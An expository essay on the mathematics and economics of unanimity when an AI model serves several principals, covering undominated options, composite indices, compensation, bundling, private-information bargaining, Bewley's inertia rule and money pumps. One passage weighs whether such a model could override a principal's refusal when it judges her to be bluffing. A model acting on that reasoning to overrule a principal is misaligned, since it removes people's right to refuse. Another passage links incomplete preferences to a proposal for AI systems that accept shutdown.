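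For a fixed group and a long list, Hwang and colleagues give the average number of undominated options as about Γ(1/n)·m^(1−1/n), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This average grows much faster than a power of ln m. The table compares the two models for 1,000 options. Its pie figures come directly from the s^n rule because the long-list formula gives results that are too high at this size.

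| Principals | Undominated, independent | Undominated, dividing a pie | Chance of a unanimous improvement, independent | Same chance, dividing a pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 55 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 29 | 242 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 157 | 717 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 537 | 977 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Hwang and colleagues find that almost all of m options become undominated at roughly ln m / ln ln m principals. By the s^n rule, with an average waste of 1/(n+1) for n principals, a typical default has about m/(n+1)^n better alternatives, and that number drops below one when n·ln n is about equal to ln m. The threshold is only rough for lists of ordinary length. It is 3.6 principals for 1,000 options and 5.3 for a million, compared with 6.9 and 13.8 under independence. An assistant that divides a budget, a rota or a parental estate among five people is close to paralysis even if it can search a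 thousand divisions.

### Agreement between measured values

Measured preferences usually overlap somewhat. In all but one of the domains that Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues examined, the share of undominated options grew more slowly than the formula for independent preferences predicts.

Data on value dimensions are easier to find, because governments and research groups publish indices that combine several measures into one score. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, asked how often one country outranks another whatever weights the index gives to its components. This happens only when the higher country is at least as good on every component, so the test is the same as unanimity among value dimensions. They applied it to three indices:

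- The Human Development Index, from the United Nations, combines health, education and income.
- The Index of Economic Freedom has ten components, such as trade freedom and property rights.
- The Environmental Performance Index is available with its measures grouped into two, six or ten components.

In the table, "lowest rank correlation" is the smallest value of Kendall's tau between any two components. Kendall's tau is the share of country pairs that two components rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways.

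| Index | Components | Countries | Comparisons that survive every weighting | If components were independent | Lowest rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 177 | 69.8% | 25% | 0.55 |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 2 | 149 | 47.4% | 50% | −0.05 |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 6 | 149 | 4.2% | 3.1% | −0.15 |
| Environmental Performance, 2008 | 10 | 149 | 1.5% | 0.2% | −0.24 |
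| Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 157 | 6.5% | 0.2% | −0.34 |

The Human Development Index is the most favorable case for shared interests. Its three components move together because rich countries tend to have long life expectancies and good schools. In the 1998 data, the components' rank correlations were slightly higher, and 73.2% of comparisons between countries came out the same under every weighting.

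With three components and no ties, the pairwise agreement rates determine how often all three agree. On any comparison, either all three components favor the same country and all three pairs agree, or they split two to one and only one pair agrees. The share of unanimous comparisons is therefore the sum of the three pairwise agreement rates, minus one, divided by two. For 2004 those rates are 77.5%, 79% and 83%, which gives 69.75%, very close to the measured share. The same formula works for any three principals. It fails with four or more, because pairwise rates no longer determine how often a single principal disagrees with all the others.

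The ten-component indices show less agreement, but still far more than independent components would. In the bell-curve model, ten columns would reach the Index of Economic Freedom's 6.5% agreement if every pair had a correlation of a little under 0.3, and the Environmental Performance Index's 1.5% if every pair had a correlation of a little over 0.1. Some components of the Index of Economic Freedom are clearly opposed, as its lowest rank correlation indicates, but its overall agreement is still four times that of the Environmental Performance Index.

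Splitting a component into parts that conflict reduces agreement. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of components alone has no effect, since adding an exact copy of a component and splitting its weight between the two changes no comparison. Agreement falls across the three environmental rows because going from two components to ten uncovers conflicts that an average had hidden.

A designer faces the same choice when deciding how finely to divide a principal's values. If an assistant treats "comfort" as one value, it fixes an exchange rate between warmth and quiet. If it treats warmth and quiet separately, it respects a principal who refuses to trade one for the other, but it will find fewer unanimous improvements. A low number of value dimensions may therefore reflect the designer's averaging rather than a lack of conflict among the principal's values.

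Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, studied changes over time, which are closer to an assistant's problem because a country's earlier condition corresponds to the default and its later condition to the alternative. They let health and education each carry between 10% and 70% of the weight and income between 5% and 90%, and counted a rise in the Human Development Index as robust if no permitted weighting reversed it. Calculated as a simple average, the index rose between 1980 and 2013 in all 123 countries they studied, and the rise was robust in 110.

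Shorter periods gave less agreement. From 1980 to 1985 the index rose in 111 countries, but only 78 of those rises were robust. Education held steady or improved in 113 countries over those five years and health in 117, but income did so in only 69. Seth and McGillivray divided the 33 years into six periods, and only 33 countries had a robust rise in all six. More than two-thirds of countries therefore lacked a robust rise in at least one period, although most improvements over the whole span were robust. Growth raised all three components over decades, but a recession could make them move in different directions for a few years.

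### The options people disagree about

These figures average over all comparisons, including many that nobody would need help with. Among the ten countries with the highest Human Development scores in 2004, Foster and colleagues found that only four of the 45 comparisons held under every weighting. That is 9%, compared with 69.8% for all countries and the 25% expected under independence. The top countries have similar totals, so one that leads on health is likely to trail on income or education. Selecting close competitors therefore creates something like a trade-off between these measures, even though they are positively correlated across all countries.

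The options that reach an assistant for a decision have often gone through a similar selection. The housemates don't deliberate about whether to fix the boiler, because whoever notices the fault calls the landlord. They haven't decided how to use the spare room, because its possible uses are about equally good for the house but suit different people.

In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 1/2, ten principals all prefer an alternative with a chance of 79% if its shared benefit C is two standard deviations above zero, and 18% if C is one standard deviation above zero. When C is zero, only the private parts remain, and the chance is one in 1,024, as under independence. If a group has already adopted every change with a large shared benefit, C is near or below zero for its remaining choices, and the group's high overall correlation no longer helps it agree.

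Defenders of the shared-interest view can answer that much of an assistant's work consists of changes nobody contests, such as renewing the insurance, moving a delivery to a day when someone is home or catching a double payment. The inertia rule permits these even in a fairly large group, so an assistant bound by it can be useful every day. New events also keep creating the need for changes with a large shared benefit, as when a boiler breaks and the default becomes worse for everyone.

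But a designer cannot assume that the agreement rate on those tasks will hold for disputes. Two housemates who agree on 95% of all the assistant's actions may agree on only half of the questions they bring to it, and the table for r = 0 then describes their disputes better than the table for r = 0.8. For disputes over who pays and who gets what, even the r = 0 table can overstate agreement. The relevant correlation is therefore the one among options that somebody has contested.

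## Whether packages, payments and new options restore agreement

Both earlier calculations, for independent and shared preferences, assume a fixed list of options. Several economists have defended unanimity by arguing that it seems unable to produce agreement only when nobody may amend the proposals.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell suggested in 1896 that a parliament should vote on each public expense together with a plan for sharing its cost, and require near-unanimity. If the expense is worth more than it costs, some plan will leave every group better off. Ronald Coase's 1960 work led to a similar conclusion about private bargains. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) summarizes the argument that a group will make every change whose gains exceed its losses, and compensate the losers, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's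 utilities are common knowledge.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the advantages and drawbacks of unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As Miller and Vanberg (2013) summarize the argument in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future disputes they will be on faces two kinds of cost. External costs, the harm from decisions that go against them, fall to zero under unanimity. Decision costs, the time and effort spent reaching agreement, are highest under unanimity because anyone can hold out. Buchanan and Tullock thought that every worthwhile change could in principle win unanimous support, but that people might sensibly choose a weaker rule because of decision costs.

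Guttman, a later critic, objects that unanimity blocks projects that bring a majority large benefits at a small cost to a few. Miller and Vanberg reply that if the benefits exceed the cost, there must be some version of the project, with compensation for the few, that everyone could accept. This does not establish that a group can find that version and agree to it.

### Paying the people who lose

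Suppose each housemate can put a monthly price on the study. It is worth £40 to Nora, £20 to Omar and £30 to Quinn, and Pia would need £10 to put up with it. The gains exceed the loss by £80. If Pia receives £20 from Nora and £10 from Quinn, each of the four ends up £20 a month better off than with the boxes.

The same method works whenever the prices add up to more than zero, because the group can set payments that divide the surplus equally. Each person only has to weigh their own money against their own enjoyment of the house, so nobody has to compare Nora's happiness with Pia's.

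Payments can make agreement much more likely. If ten principals' prices for a random change are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, the chance that all ten like the change is 1/1,024. But the prices have a positive total half the time, whether there are ten principals, a hundred or a thousand, and when they do, those who gain can compensate those who lose.

However, payments replace the dispute over the room with a dispute over how to divide the £80. Every division is undominated, as with the pie in the previous section. Nora might offer Pia £11 while Pia holds out for £80. Measuring compensation from the default also favors whoever the default already suits, and people disagree about whether that is fair.

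Money cannot compensate for some losses. If Pia won't trade quiet for money, a rent cut cannot make up for the noise. Nor can a payment make up for triggering someone's allergy or breaking a religious prohibition. In these cases, the assistant has to offer something that protects what the principal would otherwise lose, such as quiet hours in the study.

### Bundling decisions

People can compensate one another without money by accepting several changes together. Suppose Nora wants to hold a monthly dinner, which she rates at +3 and Omar rates at −1. Omar wants a dog, which he rates at +3 and Nora rates at −1. Each would veto the other's plan on its own, but if they accept both, each gains two points.

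With K separate yes-or-no changes, an assistant can form 2^K packages, counting the one that changes nothing. If the gains from different changes add up, are independent, and follow bell curves centered on zero, then any package that changes something pleases all n principals with probability 2^(−n). The average number of packages that please everyone is therefore (2^K − 1)/2^n, so adding one change makes up for adding one principal. In the earlier calculation, forty principals required about a trillion random alternatives, and forty yes-or-no changes produce about that many packages.

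Bundles work even better if the changes are worthwhile on average. Suppose each change brings each principal an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations. The expected total gain from a bundle of K changes grows in proportion to K, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √K. A principal therefore prefers the whole bundle with probability Φ(0.3√K), where Φ is again the bell curve's cumulative probability.

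| Changes in the bundle | One principal prefers it | All ten prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 93% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99% |

Even with a hundred principals, all of them would prefer the bundle of a hundred changes in 87% of cases. An assistant that applies the inertia rule to each action separately therefore misses most of the agreement it could get by applying the rule to a year's actions together.

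The calculation fails for a principal whom the changes harm on average. If Pia works nights and most of the proposals make noise, adding more of them to the bundle makes her more likely to veto it. She would need a payment or a different kind of proposal to agree.

### Changing the proposal itself

The assistant can also adjust a single proposal. A plan for the study has d adjustable features, such as its hours, its furniture and how the housemates share the heating bill. For small changes to the default, each principal has a preferred direction and likes any change that points more toward that direction than away from it. A unanimous improvement exists if all the preferred directions lie within one half of the space of possible changes.

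The mathematician James Wendel found in 1962 how often random directions do this. If n principals' preferred directions are independent and uniformly random in d features, the chance is

2^(−(n−1)) × [C(n−1,0) + C(n−1,1) + … + C(n−1,d−1)],

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Wendel's theorem concerns points on a sphere, and its application to principals is a derivation, not a finding about real groups.

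The formula comes from counting regions. A flat boundary separates the changes each principal likes from those they dislike. With two features and ten principals, the boundaries are ten lines through a single point, which cut the plane into 20 wedges. Everyone's verdict stays the same within a wedge, and each wedge has a different pattern of approval, so 20 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns appear. Each principal is as likely to prefer any direction as its opposite, so every pattern has the same chance of appearing. The chance that universal approval appears is therefore 20/1,024, or about 2%.

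| Principals | 3 features | 5 features | 10 features | 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 40 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.05% | 5% |

The chance of agreement is one half when there are twice as many principals as features, and agreement is certain when there are as many features as principals. A fixed list of random options has to double in length for each new principal, but a flexible proposal needs only one more feature. Each principal's value dimensions still count separately, so ten principals with three dimensions each need 15 features for an even chance and 30 for certainty.

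Many real features can move in only one direction from the default. For example, the housemates can remove boxes from a full room but cannot add any. Each such restriction has the same effect on the count as another principal, so if all d features are one-way, the chance of agreement for n principals equals Wendel's chance for n + d. For ten principals, the chance falls from 9% to 2% with three features and from 100% to 50% with ten features.

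An improvement that exists may still be hard to find. With ten features, there is always some small change that all ten principals would like, but a randomly chosen one pleases them all with a chance of only 1/1,024. That chance is the same however many features the proposal has. An assistant that knows which direction of change each principal prefers can calculate a suitable change with linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many constraints at once. If it has to test proposals on the principals instead, they may lose patience before it finds one.

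The assumption of random directions is also optimistic. If the default is already efficient, no direction pleases everyone, because the preferred directions conflict. An assistant that keeps making small unanimous improvements will eventually bring the group to such a point. Adding features helps less when the current arrangement came from years of bargaining than when the group has never negotiated.

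### When a small gain is not enough

When circumstances change, a group with an efficient arrangement may get a chance to improve it. Echenique and Pourbabaee (2025), in *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States*, ask how often this happens if renegotiating is costly. In their model, people have an efficient agreement for sharing a total income of 1 in each of d possible states of the world. A random shock then raises the total in some states and lowers it in others.

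The group may divide the new totals in any way it likes, but everyone demands a minimum gain. Each person's new share must still be better than the old one after losing a fraction ε of it. If the shock is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius r, the chance that an acceptable division exists is at most

exp(−ε²d / 8r²),

which falls exponentially as states are added. With ε at 0.1, r at 1 and 4,000 states, roughly the number of stocks listed on the Nasdaq exchange, the limit is 0.67%. It applies to any number of people and to any degree of risk aversion. With so many states, the increases and decreases nearly cancel, and what remains is rarely large enough to give everyone the minimum gain.

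The result matters much less for small problems. Half of all shocks reduce the value of the total, so the chance can never exceed one half. With the same ε and r, the formula gives a lower limit than that only when there are more than about 555 states. It therefore doesn't tighten the limit for a household plan with ten features, though it could for a large insurance pool.

The exponential fall also depends on keeping ε and r fixed as the number of states, d, grows. Echenique and Pourbabaee defend a fixed ε because it is a percentage, and a 5% return means the same in a large market as in a small one. They therefore reject the objection that people should accept smaller gains when there are more states. But if the shock keeps its typical size in each state, r grows with √d and the upper limit on the chance stops falling, although the true chance may keep falling.

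They also consider agreements that waste resources. If the group could give everyone the same welfare with 90% of the income, the chance that a shock permits a gain of about 19% for everyone is at most 0.21%, again with 4,000 states. But such a group can cut the waste and make everyone better off without waiting for a shock, if the smaller gain is worth the trouble of renegotiating.

### Private values and a veto for everyone

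So far, the assistant has known what each change is worth to each principal. If it has to ask, payments give people a reason to lie. Pia can exaggerate her loss to get a larger payment, and Nora can understate her gain to pay less.

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that when everyone must agree, and each person's value is private and independent of the others', the chance that the group adopts a worthwhile change goes to zero as the group grows. In one of its examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the change is worthwhile. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) reaches a similar result, which Lehrer and Neeman extend to groups in which neighbors know something about one another's values.

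A simplified version of an example from Lehrer and Neeman shows why. Suppose a change independently has a 3/4 chance of being worth £100 to each principal and a 1/4 chance of costing them £100, and only that principal knows which. Everyone has a veto, and payments must balance on average. The argument then has five steps.

1. Anyone who reports a loss must receive £100 if the change goes ahead, or they will veto it.
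2. A principal who gains can falsely report a loss and collect this £100 on top of their £100 benefit. To keep them honest, the assistant must make telling the truth just as profitable.
3. There are on average three gainers for every loser. Each loser in a change that goes ahead therefore costs £100 in compensation, plus £200 for each of three gainers who could have made the same claim, or £700 in all.
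4. Each gainer brings in only £100 of benefit. The assistant can therefore afford the change only if, averaged over the cases in which it goes ahead, there are at least seven gainers for every loser. That means no more than one principal in eight loses.
5. The actual share of losers averages one in four, and it varies less as the group grows. A group with few enough losers becomes very rare.

For this example it is possible to calculate the best that any payment scheme can do.

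| Principals | Gains exceed losses | Everyone gains without payments | Highest chance of adoption with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 32% | 63% |
| 10 | 92% | 6% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | practically 0 | 4% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | practically 0 | 0.3% |

Payments are still useful in small groups. With four principals, they let the group adopt most worthwhile changes, and with ten they make adoption about seven times as likely. With a hundred principals they achieve almost nothing, even though the change is nearly always worthwhile.

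Lehrer and Neeman attribute the problem to each member's shrinking influence as the group grows. People who gain from a change report honestly only because a false report might stop it. In a larger group, one report is less likely to decide the matter, so the incentive to lie outweighs that risk. They prove that, in very large groups, the outcome stops depending on what people want. Either the default stays in place or the group forces a change on some of its members.

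An important exception arises when principals' values are correlated, because an assistant can then sometimes detect lies by checking one person's report against the others'. Earlier economists showed that even slight correlation can be enough to carry out almost any decision rule. Lehrer and Neeman reply that those schemes require the designer to know exactly how each person's preferences relate to their beliefs about everyone else, which they think is unrealistic in a large group. Their own theorem covers only schemes that treat people anonymously. An assistant that has worked with the same four people for years might know enough to use such a scheme, but a city's assistant probably would not.

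### Linking many decisions

Bundling decisions can also make people more honest. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein propose giving each person a budget of claims. The budget lets people say that any one decision matters enormously to them, but not that every decision does.

An extended version, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), gives an example in which two people face a yes-or-no choice, and each values a yes at −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance. When they disagree, the group would do best to side with whoever cares more. But if it asks, both will claim to care a lot, so it can only flip a coin, and it makes the wrong decision one time in eight overall. Suppose instead that they face two such choices at once, and each person must mark exactly one as important. Someone who cares more about one choice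 then has an incentive to mark that one, and errors fall to one in sixteen.

In another example, which involves payments, two people consider two public projects that cost £0.75 each. Each person values each project at £1 with probability 2/3 and at nothing otherwise. If the group decides on the projects separately, the best scheme in which people report their values honestly has to abandon a project in 2/7 of the cases where only one person wants it. The expected loss over the two projects is 4/63, or about 6p. Linking the projects reduces this to about 1p, but then a person who values neither may still have to pay. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore give a variant that reverts to separate decisions whenever somebody values neither project. Its expected loss is a third of that from separate decisions, and nobody has a reason to refuse to take part.

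In the general scheme, each person reports their preferences on K similar decisions, and the reports must match the frequencies the designer expects. If Pia strongly opposes about one proposal in ten, she can report strong opposition to five out of fifty. The assistant then treats the reports as true and chooses the efficient outcome for each decision. Pia gains nothing by using a strong objection on a proposal she hardly minds, because she then can't use it on one she hates. The loss from imperfect information shrinks roughly as 1/√K, so it halves when the number of decisions quadruples. For bargains between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined scheme in which the loss falls exponentially.

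*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a mistake in the original proof's limit on the number of lies people would tell. It gives an example in which a person whose true preferences don't fit the budget tells two lies when one would be enough, because the single lie would leave them worse off. The share of false reports still goes to zero as decisions accumulate, so the main result stands.

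Linking is the best answer to the problem of private values, but it requires many decisions of the same kind. The designer must also know how often people have each preference, and the preferences must be independent across people and decisions. Linking is plausible for a household's frequent choices about chores and guests, but not for a decision it may make only once, such as selling the house.

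Jackson and Sonnenschein also change what people can veto. Each person can reject the whole package after seeing the outcomes, and the default then applies to every decision. When there are many decisions, hardly anyone wants to reject the package if it is worth more than the default to each person on average. But a person who accepts it also accepts some decisions they would have vetoed if they could veto each one separately.

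### Bargaining in the laboratory

In Miller and Vanberg's 2013 study, 48 Oxford students divided £20 in groups of three. Each student proposed a division and voted on the others' proposals, and then a computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity, where any member could block an agreement.

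This gap was partly due to the need for an extra vote, but people were also more likely to reject a proposal that offered them about as much as they could expect from waiting. They rejected such proposals 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg suggest that under majority rule a person who refuses risks being left out of the next deal, while under unanimity the next proposer has to include them.

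Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with 101 students in groups of three or seven. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50. The sum now halved after each failure.

| First-round proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

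Larger groups agreed less often under both rules. The gap between the rules did not widen as groups grew, although Buchanan and Tullock had expected unanimity's relative disadvantage to increase. Again, people were not generally tougher under unanimity. Among those offered less than an equal share under unanimity, 57% accepted in groups of three and 75% in groups of seven.

The proposals help explain why groups of seven did so well. Under unanimity, nearly two-thirds of proposers in these groups asked for roughly an equal share, and the other members cast 91% of their votes in favor. If those members had each voted independently and approved at the small groups' rate of 84%, only 35% of proposals would have passed. This supports the view that groups can adapt their proposals to the voting rule.

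There is less evidence on holdouts. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which one member of each three-person group could hold out by vetoing majority decisions. The veto got that member a larger share but hurt the group by delaying agreement. Holdouts over land, oil fields and bonds involve far larger sums than the experiment did.

All these experiments were easier than many real disputes. The students knew how much money there was and what each offer was worth to everyone in cash, and nobody liked the default because every failure to agree reduced the total. The results are good evidence that people can divide a known surplus under unanimity, but they don't show whether people would agree if some preferred the default and nobody else could tell how strongly.

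### What an assistant gains from knowing preferences

An assistant that already knew everyone's preferences would not have to pay people to report them honestly. In the example with £100 gains and losses, it could raise the adoption rate from 40% to 92% for ten principals and from 0.3% to nearly 100% for a hundred. It could also calculate adjustments to a proposal instead of finding them by trial and error.

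The assistant could also recognize a holdout. If it knew that Pia would be better off with the study and a £30 payment, the inertia rule would let it go ahead even if she said no. Whether it should is debatable, because many people want a right to refuse, not just a guarantee that they won't lose. If the principals keep that right, the assistant can see that Pia is bluffing but cannot override her refusal. Someone still has to decide how to divide the surplus, but a designer can do this in advance, for instance by having the assistant split every surplus equally.

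Other obstacles would remain even with perfect knowledge. If the default is already efficient, no change would benefit everyone. A change may be worth less than the trouble of making it, and some principals will not accept money or anything else in exchange for what they would lose.

In practice the assistant has to learn preferences from what people say and do, and both can be misleading. If Pia knows that her payment depends on how much noise bothers her, she has a reason to complain about noise for months beforehand. Observing her behavior instead of asking her makes lying harder but doesn't remove the incentive. A budget of objections limits exaggeration when decisions recur, and in a small household the payments needed to keep people honest are often affordable. Neither remedy helps much when a large group faces a single important decision. Lehrer and Neeman conclude that large groups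 should leave more decisions to smaller ones. An assistant could do the same by asking only the principals whom a change affects, if it can identify them.

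## Whether an assistant must stand still when no option is unanimously better

Sometimes no package, payment or redesign gets everyone to agree. The four housemates are in that position if Pia won't take money for lost quiet and nobody can think of a better study. No two of their options are comparable, so their preferences don't determine what the assistant should do. Doing nothing needs a justification too, because it means keeping the boxes, which is one of the incomparable options.

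### Bewley's inertia assumption

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that had circulated since 1986, set out to state the inertia rule precisely and defend it. The paper is about one person facing uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, Π, instead of a single one. If E_π(x) is the average payoff of x under the distribution π, then

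the person prefers x to y if and only if E_π(x) > E_π(y) for every π in Π.

One unfavorable distribution is enough to block a change, just as one housemate's objection is. Hill (2018) notes that incomplete preferences arise naturally in groups, so the theory also applies to several people who disagree.

Suppose someone thinks the chance of a wet summer is between 40% and 60%. They would buy a bet that pays £1 if the summer is wet for less than 40p, and sell one for more than 60p. Between those prices, neither buying nor selling is better than not betting at every probability in their range, so they do neither. Bewley thought this might explain why people who disagree so rarely bet against each other.

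To produce this reluctance, Bewley needs two assumptions about behavior in addition to the set of distributions. The first is that people choose undominated plans. The second, inertia, is that when a new option takes them by surprise, they change plans only if the new plan is better under every distribution. He writes that inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it, and that it would be equally rational to choose a plan that is incomparable to the initial position.

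One argument for inertia is that it simplifies life by reducing the number of changes of plan. It also keeps people from going in circles, because each change they accept improves on the plan before it.

However, inertia can make people miss gains, as one of Bewley's own examples shows. A person will earn 3 or 5 next year and puts the chance of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3. They borrow 2 to spend now. Later, someone unexpectedly offers them insurance that pays 2 if income is low and costs 1 if it is high. A little of this insurance is worth buying if the chance of low income is 1/3 but not if it is 1/6, so under inertia they decline. If they had foreseen the offer, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy some insurance, which would have raised their expected utility at every probability in the range.

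Bewley concedes that ignoring a possible offer is irrational here, however unlikely the offer is. But he argues that nobody can plan for everything, and that powerful computers wouldn't help because the limit is imagination. This excuse is weaker for an assistant that has run the same household for years, since it can foresee many of the offers it will get.

### What the free-choice rule permits

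A designer who rejects inertia can keep Bewley's other assumption, that choices should be undominated. This gives the free-choice rule, which permits all four of the housemates' options. Under this rule, disagreement among principals gives the assistant more discretion, as it can for a public agency that answers to several overseers.

In a larger group with independent preferences, the rule excludes almost nothing, so an assistant that picks at random from the permitted options does little better than one that picks from the whole list.

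The permitted options can include one that most principals hate. Suppose Quinn wants to turn the spare room into a drum room, which Quinn rates at 9 and the other three rate at 1. The drum room is Quinn's favorite, so no other option is better for everyone, and the free-choice rule permits it. The rule would still permit the drum room if Quinn had 99 housemates who all rated it last. The narrower test, which allows only options that somebody ranks first, permits it too.

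The rule also needs care when results are uncertain. Suppose two builders each offer an even chance of a study or a workshop, and whenever one would build a study, the other would build a workshop. The second builder also gives every housemate £10, so all four have reason to prefer the second. But an assistant that compares results case by case would always be comparing a study with a workshop, and £10 may not make either one better for everyone, so the assistant could turn the money down. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues against permitting such choices. It defends the principle that people must prefer a gamble that gives them the same chances of outcomes they like more. An assistant can follow this principle by comparing each principal's average rating of each gamble as a whole.

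### Three permitted steps to a worse result

A series of choices can go wrong even if the free-choice rule permits each one. Suppose the assistant considers one offer at a time and starts with the boxes.

1. It replaces the boxes with the study, which the housemates rate at 9, 7, 4 and 8. Only Pia objects, so the two are incomparable.
2. A carpenter offers to turn the study into the workshop, rated at 6, 8, 7 and 4. Omar and Pia prefer the workshop and the others prefer the study, so the assistant may switch.
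3. The carpenter then offers to restore the study, but without its best desk. Everyone rates this version one point lower than the original, at 8, 6, 3 and 7. Nora and Quinn prefer it to the workshop and the others don't, so the assistant may switch again.

All four now have a study they like less than the one they gave up. If the carpenter could repeat the last two steps, charging a little each time, the group would lose money on every round. Economists call this a *money pump*.

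The inertia rule would have stopped the assistant at step one. But if an assistant applies the rule one step at a time, it can also miss a change that everyone prefers. Suppose the house already has the poorer study, and the only way to get the better one is to accept the workshop first and then trade it in. Nora and Quinn object to the workshop, so the assistant refuses it and never gets the better study, even though everyone prefers that study to the present one.

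Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule that avoids both faults. Petersen wrote it to support Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that willingly shut down. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences, and John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with such preferences follow plans worse than others available to them.

Petersen distinguishes money pumps that an agent's preferences force on it from those they merely allow. The carpenter's offers are the second kind, because the assistant could have refused either one. If an agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, and the agent knows the results of its choices, it can never be forced into a loss, even if it doesn't look ahead.

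To prevent the avoidable losses, Petersen has the agent choose among whole plans and refuse any that is worse than another acceptable plan it could have followed earlier. At step three, the assistant would refuse the poorer study because it had passed up the better one. Petersen proves that this works for agents that reconsider their plans at each step and for agents that reason backward from the end. The proofs also cover uncertainty, but for agents that reconsider, they require that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

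This protection requires the assistant to remember its rejected options, so its history affects what it may do. A newly installed assistant that found the workshop in place could accept the poorer study, while the old assistant could not. In a large group, the record would rarely matter. If rankings are independent, the chance that all n principals prefer a given rejected option to the next offer is 1/2^n. After sixteen rejections, the average number of rejected options that everyone prefers to the next offer is 1 for four principals and 1/64 for ten.

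A more serious problem is that the first choice is still arbitrary and constrains later ones. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that the choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. That reply addresses what the agent is willing to do, which is what matters for Thornley's proposal, but it is less reassuring for Nora, who has to live with the workshop even if the assistant might have chosen the study.

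The proofs also assume stable preferences. If Quinn moves out, the workshop becomes better than the boxes for everyone who remains, and a plan that ends with the boxes is no longer acceptable. The rule excludes only sequences of choices that leave all the principals worse off, so it still allows the drum room, which leaves most of them worse off.

### Rae's objection and Tullock's reply

Inertia protects principals from such choices, but it favors those who like things as they are. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, traced the ideal of unanimous consent from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock and concluded that it is logically unattainable. When people disagree about an issue that must end one way or another, someone has to live with an outcome they did not agree to. Keeping the boxes imposes such an outcome on Nora, Omar and Quinn, just as building the study would impose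 one on Pia.

Rae cites a remark by the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom that government inaction is as much a policy choice as action is. A legislature must either approve a proposed public works project or reject it, and rejection also has consequences. Requiring unanimity only for approval treats those consequences as if they harmed no one. Rae points out that under this rule he could refuse to give up his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went hungry.

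*In Search of Optimum "Relative Unanimity"* (Cebula and Kafoglis, 1982) quotes James Fishkin, who also rejected near-unanimity for similar reasons. He argued that deprivations a government fails to prevent can be as terrible as those it imposes.

Tullock (1975) defended voluntary exchange in his reply, *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*. He noted that markets leave no unanimous improvement available when trades don't affect outsiders. He thought effects on outsiders were usually trivial, so markets came close to this result. He also observed that modern welfare states mostly move money between members of the middle class, and relatively little from the rich to the poor. If he was right, taking away the coat owner's veto doesn't ensure that anyone feeds the child. He cited research on redistribution that both givers and receivers want, which even a unanimity rule would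 permit.

Tullock's book with Buchanan contains a fuller defense. Its chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* considers an oil driller whose equipment is more modern than most of his rivals'. He may welcome a collective limit on drilling, but if a majority sets the quotas, the others can set them at his expense. He is safe from this only if the group needs his consent.

Rae quotes another of the book's examples, in which a factory's smoke harms its neighbors. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if the harm is real, some plan to install filters and compensate whoever loses could win everyone's consent, leaving aside the cost of organizing it. They conclude that if no such plan exists, the harm is only apparent. This is the weakest part of their defense, because Mailath and Postlewaite's result on private values makes a large group's failure to agree poor evidence that nobody is suffering.

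Even Buchanan and Tullock expected people to agree on rules weaker than unanimity for many decisions. Cebula and Kafoglis treat Rae's position as a special case of Buchanan and Tullock's, in which the group loses more from blocked decisions than it gains with each move from majority rule toward unanimity. Whether a particular household or agency fits that case depends on what happens while it waits for agreement.

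The moral disagreement is harder to resolve with evidence. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take seriously the complaint that unanimity treats both options and people unequally, but reply that anyone who wants to override the status quo needs a standard for judging it. Buchanan doubted that any such standard existed apart from agreement. According to a Liberty Fund essay (2013), he used the status quo only as a starting point for analysis and gave it no moral weight.

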